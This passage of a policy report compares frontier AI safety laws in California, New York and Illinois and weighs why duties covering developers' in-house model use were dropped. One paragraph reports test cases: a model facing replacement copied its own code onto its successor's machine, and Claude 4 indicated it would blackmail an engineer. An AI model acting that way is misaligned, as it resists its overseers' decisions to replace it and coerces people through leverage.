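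On 1 December Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report, though he did not name them. McNerney has promised safety standards and compulsory evaluations. Senator Josh Becker has proposed the Frontier AI Safety Act, which Wolffe calls a "pacing" bill. According to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (October 2026), it would make major developers devote a percentage of their research to safety, publish what they spend and submit to independent verification. The bill would affect work inside a company before any release, but it would not cap automated research, because a company could automate both its safety research and its other research.

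Wiener will not be in the Legislature to carry the bills because voters elected him in November to Nancy Pelosi's former seat in Congress. He has pledged to introduce AI safety legislation there.

Newsom said on 1 December that he would issue another executive order the following week, "amplifying" the draft bills and letting state agencies begin administrative work before the legislature votes. The agencies could use the time to recruit staff or prepare standards, but an order to state agencies cannot make a company report its computing power or limit what its models do in-house. Becerra and the legislature would have to pass a law to impose those requirements.

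## Why internal-use duties were cut: explanations and the cases of New York and Illinois

The recommendations of November 2026 would bring back several duties that California's legislature had written into earlier bills. Their chances depend partly on why the earlier duties failed. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047 with its rules on in-house use intact, and Newsom vetoed the whole bill. In 2025 the legislature itself amended SB 53 so that its internal-use assessments would not be public, before the bill reached him.

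### Industry pressure and the threat to leave

The best evidence that industry pressure narrowed SB 53 is the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's list of concessions to opponents. The list includes the move to confidential summaries, but not who wanted it. OpenAI was not a registered opponent but apparently had objections too. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) mentions concerns about SB 53 from OpenAI and similar companies but doesn't explain them.

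The same article states that Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because of the technology industry's objections. That one-line summary, which a reporter wrote more than a year later, is more certain than the evidence allows, because Newsom also gave other reasons.

Companies can also pressure a state by suggesting that they or their staff might leave. OpenAI came close to this in August 2024, when it warned that state laws would drive engineers out of California. But leaving may not free a company from the rules. Wiblin points out that California can, within limits, regulate companies that do business there, wherever they have their headquarters. Moving the research itself might help a company avoid the rules, but Wiblin doubts that companies could move all their researchers within months. A company also seems unlikely to relocate over whether its risk assessments went to the public or to a state office.

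Lobbying totals would not explain why the duties were cut, because even an exact figure would not show whether anyone had spent the money on this clause. Polling helps little more. Wiblin writes that even before the incidents of 2026, about three-quarters of Californians wanted the government to require safety testing of advanced AI, but he doesn't give the pollster, the date or the question. If he is right, lawmakers were not following public opinion when they weakened SB 53. But someone could easily favour safety testing while thinking only of products they might use themselves.

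### The governor's veto and his ambitions

Wiener had reason to cut anything from SB 53 that Newsom seemed likely to reject. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 the year before, and Wiener based the new bill on the report by Newsom's experts. The duty to publish internal-use assessments went beyond that report, which made it an obvious clause to cut.

This account doesn't easily explain why the drafters cut the independent audits, which the committee thought matched the experts' emphasis on independent evaluation. In February 2026 Wiener predicted that audits could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast. That suggests he saw Newsom as the obstacle, but it isn't direct evidence of what Newsom's office asked for. Seven months later Newsom himself asked his agencies to study outside verification.

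Newsom's presidential ambitions are a weaker explanation, because they could have led him to oppose strict rules or to support them. He presumably had them both when he vetoed SB 1047 and when he called for stricter rules two years later.

### Doubts about the evidence

Some lawmakers may have thought the dangers too speculative to justify strict rules. In September 2025, the committee's staff discussed this problem as the "evidence dilemma," a term from the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by nearly 100 experts. A government that acts on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove useless, but if it waits for more evidence, it may act too late.

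Staff acknowledged that experts disagreed considerably about deceptive or uncontrollable AI, in part because there was still little evidence. Most of the staff's examples came from tests. In one experiment, a model due to be replaced inserted its own code into the computer meant for its successor. In another, researchers told Anthropic's Claude 4 that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge was having an affair, and the model indicated that it would blackmail him.

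Doubt about the evidence explains Newsom's veto of SB 1047 better than it explains the cuts to SB 53. He had complained that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis. A legislator who finds the evidence thin, however, has a reason to ask for more. Publishing the internal-use assessments would have provided some, but the cuts made them confidential.

### Trade secrets and security

The explanation that best fits the move to confidential summaries is the worry that rivals, criminals or foreign governments might learn too much from published documents. This was also close to the official reason, although the redactions allowed in the July text would have addressed much of the concern.

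Secrecy does not explain why SB 53 lost its audits, since an auditor can read a company's secrets and be bound to keep them.

### Federal preemption

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law on the same subject. On 11 December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that discouraged states from regulating AI and sought a uniform national policy. Broadband Breakfast described the order as a threat to SB 53. Wiener thought it was outrageous for the federal government to neither regulate AI nor let the states do so.

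The order cannot have caused the cuts to SB 53, because Newsom had signed the bill more than two months earlier. But lawmakers may already have expected federal rules. SB 53 lets OES accept compliance with equivalent federal rules on reporting incidents, so its drafters had at least planned for them. That clause concerns incidents, though, and gives no reason to keep internal-use assessments from the public.

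### New York: from the developer's own use to release

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act offers a cleaner test because its treatment of in-house use changed after the legislature passed it. The New York State Senate bill introduced in March 2025 defined "deploy" to include a developer's own use of a model. The version the legislature passed in June, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), kept that meaning. It defined deploying as "to use a frontier model" or to make it available to others, with exceptions for training or developing the model, evaluating it or other frontier models, and complying with the law.

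The June text imposed no duty before training. But a large developer would have had to write and publish a safety protocol, record its tests and put safeguards in place before its staff used a model for ordinary work. It could not have used the model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The exception for development covered only the model being developed, so a company whose engineers used one model to write code for the next would apparently have counted as deploying the first.

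California's committee compared the RAISE Act with SB 53 that September. It discussed reporting deadlines, fines and transparency reports, but not the two definitions of "deploy", which were probably the most important difference for in-house use.

New York's final law, *S. 8828*, repealed the June text and replaced it with one modelled on SB 53. "Deploy" now means making a model available to a third party. The table compares both New York versions with the law Illinois adopted in July 2026.

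| | New York, June 2025 | New York, final | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is ordinary in-house use "deployment"? | Yes | No | No |
| Is in-house use that creates an unreasonable risk banned? | Yes | No | No |
| Internal-use summaries for the state | None | Confidential, every three months or on another agreed schedule | Confidential, every three months or on another agreed schedule |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
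| Stolen model weights | Reportable if the theft shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable if death or bodily injury results | Reportable if death or bodily injury results |
| Highest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York and California require very similar frameworks and transparency reports. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls them identical, but New York asks developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each risk. New York is also stricter in a few other ways. A developer that wants to send its internal-use summaries less often needs the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which may pass the summaries to other government bodies.

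New York also forbids a large developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, even if the company never releases the model. But the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and includes no information about its models.

The timing suggests that the cuts in New York came from Governor Kathy Hochul. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, reports that she signed the bill on 19 December 2025, negotiated a "chapter amendment" (a follow-up bill that changes a newly signed law), and signed that amendment on 27 March 2026. An article on the legal news site JD Supra reports that lawmakers agreed to her changes to get the bill through, and that she and legislative leaders used California's law as the framework. The state senate then approved the amendment by 58 votes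 to 1, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. That vote is poor evidence that senators preferred the weaker text, because they were honoring an agreement with the governor.

It is still unclear whether Hochul objected to the rules on in-house use. She may only have wanted New York's law to match California's, and replacing the whole text would have removed those rules too.

The legislature had already removed outside audits before it sent Hochul the bill. The bill required them when introduced, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but the text passed in June did not. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) claims that New York passed an audit duty and then dropped it in negotiations under heavy industry influence. That conflicts with the passed text, though industry may well have pressed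 for the change.

### Illinois: audits that cover in-house use

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. Like the final New York law, it does not treat in-house use as deployment. But from 2028 it requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* presents this requirement as the notable difference from California and New York.

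The audits cover in-house use, although the audit clause doesn't mention it. The auditor must check compliance with a whole section of the act, which includes the duties to follow a safety framework and to send the state internal-use summaries. An auditor would therefore have to check whether the company followed its own process before using a model extensively in-house, protected unreleased weights as promised, and sent its summaries.

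The company must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Readers in Illinois, unlike those in California, may therefore learn whether a company has sent its summaries. The summaries themselves are exempt from Illinois's freedom of information law.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out that these audits compare a company's conduct with its own framework and don't judge whether its safeguards are adequate. A company could use a dangerous model in-house and still pass if its framework allowed that use. The center also warns that auditors can do little with vague commitments, such as a statement that a company "may" consult outside experts.

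Illinois also protects trade secrets by letting a developer limit auditors' notes, forbid them to take copies and require them to read documents on its premises. California could have used similar rules to keep its audit requirement in 2025.

The industry was divided. *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both hired lobbyists in Springfield, the state capital, and supported the bill. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, welcomed the laws in the three states as "a de facto nationwide approach" in the absence of federal rules. Statehouse sources told Moore that the industry preferred similar state laws to a patchwork. Capitol News Illinois reported that lawmakers were pursuing a national standard of this kind "at the urging of industry lobbyists".

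The trade associations opposed the audits. *Illinois Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Accountability Bill* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that a TechNet representative told legislators that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress thought the requirement premature because there were no certified auditors or agreed methods. Representative Daniel Didech, who carried the bill in the House, replied that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the work. The objections are serious, but they apply equally to audits of released models and audits of in-house use.

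The Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0. Lawmakers made concessions, moving the start date from 2027 to 2028 and clarifying who could act as an auditor and how companies could protect proprietary information. Schweikert says they addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency and Secure AI, a nonprofit that supported the audits.

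### Which explanations fit all three states

Industry influenced the laws in all three states but did not always weaken them. In Illinois, the leading developers accepted audits that the trade associations opposed, and the legislature kept the audits. The developers also got a law that closely followed those of California and New York, in which a company can use a model heavily in-house without having "deployed" it. Industry pressure is therefore a better explanation for the similarities among the three laws than for any particular cut.

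The governor's power to block a bill could explain what happened in California in 2024 and in New York. In both states the legislature passed a bill that restricted risky in-house use, and the restriction disappeared once the bill reached the governor. The Illinois legislature never sent Pritzker such a restriction, so Illinois does not count against this explanation. The cuts to SB 53 fit it only if Newsom's office asked for them or Wiener guessed what the office wanted, and there is no direct evidence of either.

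Concern about secrecy could explain why all three laws keep the internal-use summaries from the public. It cannot explain why New York dropped its ban on risky in-house use, because a company can obey a ban without publishing anything.

Lawmakers' doubts about the evidence do not explain well why internal-use duties were cut, except in the case of the California veto. New York's legislature passed its restrictions on in-house use in June 2025, and Illinois legislators voted for audits in May 2026. Both votes took place before the Hugging Face attack, despite any doubts the legislators had.

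Trump's order could have influenced Hochul, who signed the RAISE Act eight days later. But Illinois adopted a stricter law less than seven months after the order. Representative Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz, who led the House Democrats' working group on AI, told Moore that whatever the legislators did would receive "intense scrutiny", including from the federal level.

The remaining explanations apply mainly to California. A threat to leave is most serious for the state where so many leading AI companies are based, and the presidential ambitions in question are Newsom's own.

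Not much can be proved from three states, especially when two of them borrowed from the first. If Wiener had written SB 53 so that "deploy" included internal use, New York and Illinois might have copied that instead, so the similar wording may result from one decision in California rather than the same pressures in each state. All three states also passed a law, and bills elsewhere may have failed for different reasons. Several of the explanations could be true at once. Messages between Wiener, the governor's office and the companies from the summer of 2025, when the drafters rewrote SB 53, would probably be more useful evidence than a fourth state.
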